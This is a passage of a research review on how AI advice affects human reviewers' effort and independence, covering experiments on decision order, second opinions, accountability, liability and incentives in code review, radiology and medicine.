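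AI can also make reviewers spend extra effort on something other than the code they were asked to review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which an AI wrote code to fix the problems that reviewers had pointed out. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these fixes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the original code. In a later trial, the researchers hid the fixes from reviewers unless they clicked to see them, and the slowdown disappeared. The longer reviews in the first trial are therefore not evidence that reviewers examined the original code more carefully.

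### Measuring care with planted bugs

A direct test would randomly split code changes into two groups, plant the same bugs in both, and show reviewers an AI review for only one group. The most useful bugs are those the AI misses, because reviewers can find the others by reading its comments. If reviewers caught fewer of the bugs the AI missed when they could see its review, the review would have weakened their own search, even if they and the AI together caught more bugs overall.

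Such a test would need about 390 bugs that the AI had missed in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50 to 40 per cent, and more if the same people reviewed several of them. Tufano and colleagues had about 96 opportunities to catch a planted problem in each condition, and ChatGPT had missed the problem in only a little over half of them.

Counting review comments would be a poor way to measure checking effort. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that classified 44 per cent of review comments as not useful. As in other tests with planted errors, the bug counts would be more informative if combined with a record of which lines people read.

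Researchers could label identical code as AI-written or human-written in the same experiment. They would have to give every group the same number of changes to review and the same deadline. Otherwise, reviewers who missed bugs because an AI author had doubled their workload would look complacent. A company could run the experiment on real work if its software automatically kept planted bugs from being merged.

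## Experiments on judging first and on showing disagreement

Tufano and colleagues suggested showing programmers an automated review only after they have inspected the code themselves. Their experiment did not test that order, but researchers in medicine and elsewhere have compared people who see an AI's answer immediately with people who must decide first.

### Radiologists who decide before seeing the AI

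In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists use an AI their employer was considering adopting to help read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, the radiologists recorded whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's answers as soon as they opened the image. The other eight recorded a provisional answer for every finding, clicked a button to reveal the AI's answers, and could then revise their own. In both groups, a red triangle marked any finding that the AI rated at least 60 per cent likely.

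The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the image earlier had reported it. To make the task harder, they favoured images that those radiologists had disagreed about.

| | AI's answers shown at once | AI's answers shown after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
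| AI-marked findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first did not seem to take longer, but with so few radiologists the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute per image. The experiment also had no group without AI, so the times don't show whether either arrangement made people work harder than they would have alone.

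Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because only 7 per cent of the findings were present. A radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93 per cent and beaten both groups. The last two rows, which cover the findings on which radiologists usually agree, are more useful. They suggest that seeing the AI's answers immediately helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

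The red triangles give a cleaner measure of the AI's influence. Ratings of 58 and 62 per cent are almost the same, but only a finding rated 62 per cent gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the triangles at once reported 20 per cent of the findings rated just below the cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above it. Those who decided before seeing the triangles reported 25 and 40 per cent. They rarely changed an answer afterwards, so most of their 15-point increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The increase was 13 points larger in the group that saw the triangles at once, which is a rough estimate of how much a triangle alone could affect their decisions.

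This influence was mostly limited to less serious findings. When the AI marked a finding that needed urgent care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67 and 65 per cent). Fogliato and colleagues think radiologists may have put more effort into those diagnoses. That would fit the economic models, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

Five of the 24 radiologists the researchers initially selected didn't finish. If the two groups started out equal in size, four of those five were in the group that had to decide first. Those who finished may have been unusually patient.

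### Requiring a first answer in other tasks

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time suggested what to remove. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. These participants either decided first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

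When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start picked the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people using the forcing designs and 49 per cent for people without AI. Across all the questions, accuracy was almost the same with the forcing designs (57 per cent) as with immediate suggestions (56 per cent). Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that people using the forcing designs did slightly worse when it was right, at about 67 per cent instead of 72.

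These results are only indirect evidence for deciding first, because the three forcing designs did about equally well, so just making people wait might work too. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people took. Participants rated the task as no more difficult with the forcing designs than when the AI's suggestion was shown at once.

The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

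*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test with professionals. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a chatbot built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One group of 27 saw the chatbot's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. Graders gave the doctors who saw the AI first an average of 85 per cent and those who answered first 82, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the parts of the score that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher.

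Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI first took 631. That gap could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became clearer when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the group that answered first, so leaving them out may have made the groups less comparable. Even if the difference is real, the doctors who answered first must have spent some of the extra time reading the analysis and entering a second set of answers.

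Order can matter even when nobody has to commit to an answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews swayed people's opinions more when they came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. But early help can be useful. *It Depends on the Timing* found that teams designing a new product made better decisions when a chatbot helped in the first half of their discussion than in the second. Unlike a second opinion, which gives a verdict, that chatbot supplied facts the teams needed.

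### Three kinds of independence

A radiologist who decides before seeing the AI's answer is independent of it in the sense that the answer can't influence that decision. "Independent" can also mean that two judges don't tend to make the same errors, or that neither knows the other exists, and hiding the AI's answer doesn't ensure either of these.

Shared errors can make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 200 of 1,000 cancers, and neither sees the other's answers. If their misses are unrelated, they will miss about 40 of the same cancers. But suppose 200 of the cancers are faint, and the radiologist and the AI each miss 160 of the faint ones and 40 of the 800 clear ones. Even if nothing else links their errors, they will miss about 130 of the same cancers.

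This also affects how often the AI can prompt her to look again. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, the AI flags 160 of the 200 cancers she missed. If both tend to miss faint cancers, it flags only 70, and its agreement with her on the other 130 may wrongly reassure her. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality lists confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, among the risks for clinicians who use AI.

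The radiologist and the AI can make the same errors because they are looking at the same image, or because the AI learned from radiologists. A system trained on radiologists' labels can learn to miss what the labellers tend to miss. Eight of the 19 veterinary radiologists had experience labelling X-rays to train AI.

Seeing the person's answer can also make the AI's opinion less independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers examined 29 cases from each group and found that the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 14 cases when the doctor answered first, but in only one when the chatbot went first. The chatbot had instructions to analyse each case independently, but it seems to have copied the doctors. A doctor might then take its agreement as confirmation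 when it was partly repeating the doctor's own answers. The software could prevent this by running the AI's analysis before giving it the doctor's answers.

Doctors and radiologists who decided first also knew that an AI's answer was coming, which might have made them relax or take more care to avoid being contradicted. Buçinca and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the first answers of people who expected an AI's suggestion with those of people who had no AI, but they reported only the final answers.

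In the diagnosis trial, doctors who knew that the chatbot would comment scored 75 per cent before they saw its analysis. In an earlier study by the same research team, doctors with only conventional resources, such as medical databases, had a median score of 74 per cent on the same cases. This rough comparison gives no sign that expecting the AI's comments made the doctors' first answers worse. But the two studies used different doctors and graders, and similar scores don't prove that the doctors worked equally hard.

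Since a clinic can't hide an AI system from its staff for long, it could instead tell radiologists what share of their scans the AI will check, without saying which ones, and vary that share from month to month. If they read less carefully when the share was high, the likely reason would be that they knew about the check.

### Two advisers who disagree

Visible disagreement means showing the person, or someone else, that the human and AI assessments differ. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied a related arrangement in three preregistered experiments, whose plans were published before the data were collected. Participants saw an AI's answer next to a second opinion from someone else. They therefore had to settle a dispute between two advisers, much as auditors do when an AI contradicts a client, rather than respond to an AI that contradicted them.

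In the first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They all saw an AI's answers, 15 of which were right. Three groups also saw second opinions from workers who had judged the reviews without AI. The table shows how often those workers agreed with the AI and how often they were right, which can be calculated from their agreement rates on the reviews the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

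| Source of the second opinions | Agreed with the AI | Were right | Participants' time, compared with no second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who usually agreed with the AI | 77% | 72% | No clear change |
| Workers who agreed about half the time | 50% | 52% | Longer |
| Workers who seldom agreed | 30% | 42% | Longer |

Second opinions reduced over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, but increased under-reliance, which means rejecting its answer when it is right. Even when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Accuracy did not clearly change, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If these two effects were the same at any level of AI accuracy, second opinions would improve decisions only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

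A conflicting opinion from someone who usually agreed with the AI made participants less likely to follow the AI, and the effect was almost as large when the AI was right as when it was wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant's chance of following the AI fell from 87 to 67 per cent when it was right, and from 79 to 55 per cent when it was wrong. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the conflict as a shortcut for judging how trustworthy the AI was, without working out who was right about the particular review.

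The time results are the most direct evidence in these experiments that disagreement raises effort. A second opinion that usually agreed with the AI made no clear difference to how long people took, but one that disagreed more often slowed them down. The increases were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Because they are differences between whole groups, they don't show whether people spent the extra time on the reviews where the advisers disagreed.

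Participants also probably did not read much. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. The reviews averaged about 290 words, so reading all 20 in that time would require a speed of about 2,000 words a minute. Most participants must have skimmed the reviews or relied on the advice. Some of the extra time may have been spent choosing between two labels.

The second experiment, with 516 people, varied whether the second opinion supposedly came from another worker or another AI. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was lower than without them. The source of the second opinion made no clear difference to how much people relied on the main AI. By contrast, the Strasbourg radiologists corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

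### Letting people ask for a second opinion

In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues let people request a second opinion on any review by clicking a button. About a third of the people who had the button used it at least once. Having the option no longer increased the time people took. Across all participants, having the option increased under-reliance without clearly reducing over-reliance or changing accuracy.

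The results looked better for people who did ask. The researchers matched 31 people who had asked for opinions from the workers who usually agreed with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for their matches, and showed no clear rise in under-reliance. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for their matches, but that gap could be due to chance.

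Choosing when to ask for a second opinion could help if people know when they need one, but these participants were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong. The matching used characteristics such as age, education and performance on a short reasoning test, so it could not rule out that people who asked were more conscientious. People who asked for opinions from the workers who seldom agreed with the AI showed more under-reliance on the AI.

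### Defending a first answer

People who have already decided may defend their answers instead of looking again when the AI contradicts them. The veterinary radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Those 70 were about 5 per cent of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. They also often spent little time looking at the AI's answers, so they don't seem to have re-examined the X-rays carefully before keeping their own.

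When participants still disagreed with the AI at the end, they would usually have done better to accept its answer. They disagreed with it on 11 per cent of the findings. Overall, participants were right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 94 per cent, so the AI must have been right in roughly two-thirds of those disagreements.

Fogliato and colleagues also asked the radiologists when they would want a colleague's opinion, which gives a rough measure of how inclined they were to re-examine a case when the AI agreed or disagreed with them. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once wanted a colleague's opinion on 11 per cent of the findings they reported that the AI had not marked, and on 1 per cent of those it had. For radiologists who decided first, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent. Disagreement therefore seems to have raised more doubts in people who had not yet committed to an answer.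 But these estimates are imprecise, some radiologists never asked for an opinion, and asking did not involve a real colleague.

*The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), suggests one reason people might resist AI advice that comes after they have made a decision. It argues that advice at that point makes a contradiction more obvious and can threaten senior experts, whose credibility rests on making their own decisions.

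Some people do revise their first answer. In the diagnosis trial, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the chatbot's analysis and fell in 12. The chatbot gave reasons and criticised each diagnosis, whereas the veterinary AI gave only a probability and a mark. The doctors also had to choose whether to keep or revise their answers. PRAIM's safety-net alert, which marked the suspicious area and required a response, led radiologists to change their assessment almost half the time. People may find it harder to ignore a disagreement that gives them something specific to check.

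### False alarms

Disagreement makes checking worthwhile only if it signals a higher risk of error, and frequent false alarms weaken that signal. Drawing on older research into how people use machines, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation.

False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose six of 1,000 women have cancer, and a radiologist detects five of them and clears everyone else. If an AI marks all six but also marks 50 healthy women, they will disagree on 51 women, and the radiologist will be right about 50 of them. She may still want to look again each time, because missing a cancer is much worse than wasting a minute, but she will be tempted to stop rechecking.

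About half of the veterinary AI's marks were wrong by the researchers' standard. Radiologists complained about time spent "searching for something that [they] ultimately decided isn't there". Those who decided first found the AI useful on 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent for the others. The gap was less than 10 percentage points on the first five images and as large as 30 on the last five. Perhaps the radiologists who decided first were learning to dismiss the AI, but the gap would also have widened if the others had come to find it more useful.

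Frequent false alarms don't always have this effect. In PRAIM, only about 9 per cent of the alerts had led to a cancer diagnosis by the end of the study, yet radiologists took many of them seriously. In the American hospital system that introduced an AI for blood clots, radiologists rejected a smaller share of the scans it marked over time.

The film-review experiment suggests that people have to find out that alarms are false before they start to ignore them. Workers who seldom agreed with the AI were right 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet their conflicting opinions reduced people's reliance on the AI about as much as those of better judges did. Participants apparently got no feedback, and most were reading too fast to notice the mistakes. A radiologist who checks a marked area and sees healthy tissue gets some feedback each time, so she has more opportunity to learn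 when to ignore the AI. None of these experiments both varied the rate of false alarms and timed how long people spent re-examining each case.

### Separating timing from disagreement

Having people judge first makes them follow fewer of the AI's mistakes but also less of its correct advice, so average accuracy has hardly changed. Its effect on effort is uncertain. The veterinary radiologists showed no clear change, while the doctors may have spent an extra minute or so per case. Frequent conflict between advisers made people a little slower without clearly making them more accurate.

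The effects of timing and disagreement are hard to separate, because a person who has not yet decided has no answer for the AI to contradict. When Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists for provisional answers, they also made every later disagreement with the AI plain to them. Everett and colleagues came closer to holding disagreement constant, because doctors in both groups could see a summary of where they and the chatbot differed. But the summary appeared automatically for doctors who answered first and was optional for the others. Lu and colleagues varied disagreement but always showed the AI's answer from the start.

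A better experiment would compare three groups. Two would decide first, after which one would see the AI's answer every time and the other would never see it. The third would see the AI's answer from the start, to measure the effect of timing. The researchers should also record what people look at or think about. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, for example, physicians thought aloud while they diagnosed cases with AI advice before or after their first diagnosis, or with no advice.

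For the groups that decide first, the researchers should time the search before the provisional answer separately from any second look, because disagreement could increase effort at either point. A radiologist might re-examine the scan on which the AI contradicted her, or she might read later scans more carefully so that the AI disagrees with her less often. The extra care on later scans could be more valuable, because it might also help her find cancers that the AI misses.

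## Experiments on accountability

An AI's disagreement may matter more to a radiologist if she has to explain it to somebody. Accountability is the expectation that a named person may have to justify a decision or bear its consequences. A hospital can hold her accountable for the outcome, by asking only whether her diagnosis was right, or for the process, by asking how she reached it, for example whether she compared the scan with last year's. Accountability differs from observation, such as when a colleague can see her screen but never asks her anything. It also differs from a financial incentive, such as a bonus for each cancer she finds, which gives her a reason to be right even if nobody knows her name.

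Different kinds of accountability can encourage different behaviour. Someone answerable for the process benefits from a thorough search even when it finds nothing. Someone answerable for the outcome may do well by copying an AI that is usually right, and someone who is being watched may care most about how a decision looks.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching for events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond, but it missed six of the 100 events. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid still raised the number of correct responses overall, from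 84 to 89.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, even though they knew the gauges and map were always accurate. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. But students with and without the aid said they had tried equally hard.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether holding students accountable would reduce the errors they made by relying on automation. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors, but those held accountable for other parts of the task did not.

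Both successful forms of accountability concern outcomes, but they may have worked by changing where students put their effort. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A student who must answer for her accuracy has a reason to look away from the moving target and check the gauges, so she could make fewer errors without working harder overall.

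The same approach was less successful with professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in a simulator, but the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Perhaps pilots already feel accountable whenever they fly, so an experimenter's instructions add little.

How accountable people felt predicted their behaviour better. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is accountability for the process, and how often people check is a more direct measure of effort than how many errors they make. But the study compared people who already differed in how accountable they felt, and careful people may both check more and feel more accountable.

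*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment that also varied the quality of the automation. In it, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but only when they weren't held accountable. Accountability may have made students rely less on the worse aid, but the gap could also have closed because students with the better aid made more errors.

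### Adding a second crew member

A co-pilot could catch what the pilot misses, and could also see the pilot's mistakes. Skitka's NASA report describes a test of this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both students in each pair were told to monitor the instruments, but only the pilot made responses. The co-pilot was also given 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

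Having a second person made no significant difference. On average, crews overlooked 1.85 of the six events the aid missed and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had watched as well as someone working alone, and their lapses had been unrelated, pairs would have overlooked only about 0.6 events. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size.

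The multiplication problems may explain some of the shortfall, since they took the co-pilot's attention off the instruments. Loafing may also have contributed, because nothing in the NASA design singled out the co-pilot's misses. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, individual feedback made pairs worthwhile. A related simulation with professional pilots also found that two-person crews made these errors, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

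Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not clearly help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that crews followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but not the number of events they overlooked. Learning about the possible errors therefore seems to have helped more than being told to check.

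### Keeping the AI's answer on file

Records can also make people accountable. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store AI findings with a patient's images. If a radiologist there wrongly overrules the AI, the file will show it.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether keeping a record of an AI's results affects radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions, an AI supposedly labelled each image normal or abnormal, but the researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted after one of these sessions and kept after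 the other two. In the final session, boxes also marked the suspicious areas.

The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision about those 12 patients. It leaves out one radiologist who had guessed part of the experiment's purpose.

| Session | Healthy patients sent for a scan (8 patients) | Cancer patients not sent for a scan (4 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
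| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results kept, with boxes | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The wrong labels did far more harm than keeping the results on record. Keeping the results raised unnecessary scans by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03), or about two of the 40 decisions that five radiologists made on eight patients. Missed cancers rose by about one decision in 20, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The boxes may have helped, but the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists had also had more practice by then.

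If the effect of the record is real, it conflicts with the idea that accountability makes people check the AI more critically. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that once the AI's answer is on file, agreeing with it seems safer. The radiologists expected to be judged in every session, because they believed a senior colleague would help compare their performance with that of the others. The only change was whether a disagreement with the AI would be on record.

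The researchers did not measure reading time or how the radiologists searched the images, so the radiologists could have looked just as carefully and then deferred to the AI. Their readings could not harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit, and all six radiologists co-authored the paper.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Radiologists may be right to worry about the record of an AI's findings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it and struggle to excuse an expert who missed it. An AI's mark points out the abnormality before any lawsuit begins. In a 2025 experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and other colleagues found that mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more often if an AI had detected it than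 if the AI had missed it too.

Experiments on treatment decisions point in a similar direction. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice before a patient came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

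In the newer study's scenario, a patient with ovarian cancer deteriorated after receiving either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
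|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that doctors seemed more reasonable when they accepted advice to give the standard dose than when they rejected it. But doctors who rejected that advice also gave an unusual dose, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose better isolates the effect of the AI's agreement. US adults rated doctors about 0.4 points higher when the AI had agreed with them, whichever dose the doctors gave. The AI's agreement made a clear difference to German doctors' ratings only when the dose was unusual, and to other Germans' ratings only when it was standard.

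The differences are modest, and even the lowest average is on the favourable side of the scale. Participants were also judging a dose, which doesn't involve searching for something hidden. But the results suggest that agreeing with an AI can give a doctor some legal protection whether or not she has checked its advice.

### More care or more false alarms

Liability can change a radiologist's decisions without making her examine scans more carefully. Suppose that missing a cancer is 50 times as bad for her, in lawsuits and distress, as recalling a healthy woman. To minimise the expected harm to herself, she should recall anyone whose chance of cancer is above about 2 per cent. If having the AI's mark on file makes a miss twice as bad, her threshold for marked scans falls to about 1 per cent. She will then recall a woman whose chance she puts at 1.5 per cent, whom she would otherwise have cleared,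 without spending any more time on the image.

Instead of recalling the woman, the radiologist could look again and try to find out whether the risk is closer to 0.2 per cent or 10 per cent. Liability is supposed to encourage this extra care, but a second look takes time, and the radiologist could still be sued if she clears the woman and is wrong. A recall is quick and protects the radiologist, while the woman bears the worry and the clinic pays for the tests. Liability is more likely to improve checking if somebody also holds the radiologist to account for needless recalls.

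The pattern of errors can help distinguish the two responses, as with the tennis officials and baseball umpires whose calls a camera could reverse in public. A lower threshold for flagging cancer reduces missed cancers only by increasing false alarms.

Liability could also shift effort between scans. If jurors are harsher on a radiologist who missed a cancer the AI marked, and more forgiving when the AI missed it too, she can reduce her legal risk most by concentrating on the marked scans. But a cancer on an unmarked scan will go unnoticed unless she finds it herself.

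### Naming one reviewer

When several people could do a job, each may wait for somebody else to start. Meta suspected that this was delaying code reviews that programmers had assigned to a whole team. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Peter Rigby and colleagues describe a randomised trial of about 12,500 programmers in spring 2023. When the software also assigned a recommended individual to the review, changes got reviewed much sooner.

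This is good evidence that naming a reviewer makes the review start earlier, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer finds more bugs. A named reviewer might read the code carefully because her name is on it, or approve it quickly to clear the request from her list. Either would shorten the wait. An AI reviewer could cause delays again if the named reviewer takes its comments as a sign that somebody has already started.

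### Working for an AI judge

An employer might use an AI to judge people's work because it is cheaper than a manager. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied how this affects the work. They had 208 online workers each write captions for 20 photographs, and told some that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a person would. In both groups, a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30 per cent for its image.

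| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average seconds per caption | 94 | 85 |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's score, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' score, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote more in less time, but the difference in time disappeared once the researchers accounted for pasted text. These people pasted text twice as often, probably in many cases from an AI tool, and captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write as those with it. Expecting an AI judge therefore seems to have led more people to get outside help, without making those who wrote their own captions hurry.

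ChatGPT and the human graders both gave lower scores to captions written for an AI judge than to other captions of the same length, by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation. But human graders liked longer captions, and without the adjustment for length they slightly preferred the ones written for the AI. Because the type of judge affected caption length, comparing captions of equal length removes part of the judge's effect.

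Workers said they would be happier to get a high score from a person than from ChatGPT. This fits the earlier finding that monitoring improved people's accuracy only when the observer was human.

### Responsibility beside an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which people held a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In the first, 302 people imagined assessing bank loans with a partner and then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants. Nothing in the story showed who had caused this. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average if the partner was an AI, and 40.8 if it was a person.

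The difference was larger in the other three studies, at 9 to 14 points, and it also appeared when people judged someone else in the human role. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that an AI has little freedom to act outside its assigned role, while the human could have decided otherwise. They did not preregister the studies, and all the teams were imaginary.

These participants assigned responsibility after learning of a mistake and had no loan applications to check, so their answers don't show how much effort they would have made. Someone can accept blame for an error after doing little to prevent it. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot felt as responsible as those who worked alone, but they seem to have found fewer of the defects the robot had missed. To test whether feeling responsible leads to more careful checking, researchers would have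 to measure both how responsible people felt before a task and how thoroughly they then checked.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

Bonuses can reward independent work directly. If a person values the effort of solving a problem at 2 pence and gets two-thirds of problems right, a bonus of 3 pence for each correct independent answer covers her effort on average, so she has no reason to accept the AI's answer just to save work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested bonuses of this kind on 180 people.

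Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence only when the AI's confidence was low.

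| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The flat bonus greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but many participants who said they would solve an image themselves then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some had presumably reached the same answer honestly. Others admitted choosing to solve images on which they already agreed with the AI "in order to receive the bonus".

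The number of images completed supports this. People with the flat bonus claimed to solve far more images themselves, yet they completed slightly more images than people with no bonus. If they had spent longer thinking about each one, they should have completed fewer.

The targeted bonus looks more promising, because people who could earn it completed fewer images and reported a higher mental workload. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, their accuracy was 57.3 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for people without a bonus. The p-values that Holstein and colleagues report for the differences in accuracy seem far too small. The differences in overall accuracy are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce them. The drop in direct acceptance is much too large to be explained by chance.

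An employer who pays for independence therefore needs some way to tell it from copying, such as the planted errors in sentinel auditing.

### Being seen to use AI

An audience can discourage people from copying an AI's answer even when copying it is the right decision. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people classify 50 blurred images. They gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, and then could switch to the AI's answer. Everyone had a short video call with the researcher afterwards to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus for accuracy. Half of them knew that he would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare them with the average participant.

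Participants who expected the review switched their answers on 4.5 percentage points fewer of the images than the other group, which switched on 44 per cent. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2 per cent compared with 80.9 per cent. Almog calculates that the extra answers they kept were right only about a quarter of the time. The review had no effect on their pay, and they would probably never meet the reviewer again. Of the 110 participants who expected the review, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group.

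The review didn't clearly change how long participants spent on their first answers or on deciding whether to switch, and their first answers were just as accurate. Being watched seems to have made people less willing to take advice, but it doesn't seem to have made them work harder. They had little reason to work harder on this task, since taking longer over an image did not improve accuracy. In a task where a longer search finds more, the same discomfort might lead people to prepare a better first answer.

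Bernstein's radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more when they expected a record to be kept, while Almog's participants agreed with it less when they expected a review. In the hospital, the record would expose a radiologist who had overruled an AI that proved to be right, whereas the review on the video call exposed people who had relied on the AI. In both cases, people may have avoided the choice that would look worse. A manager who reviews only how often her staff overrule the AI could therefore push them to accept its mistakes, and one who reviews only how often they follow it could push them to reject good advice. Staff would have less reason to do either if their manager reviewed what they examined before deciding.

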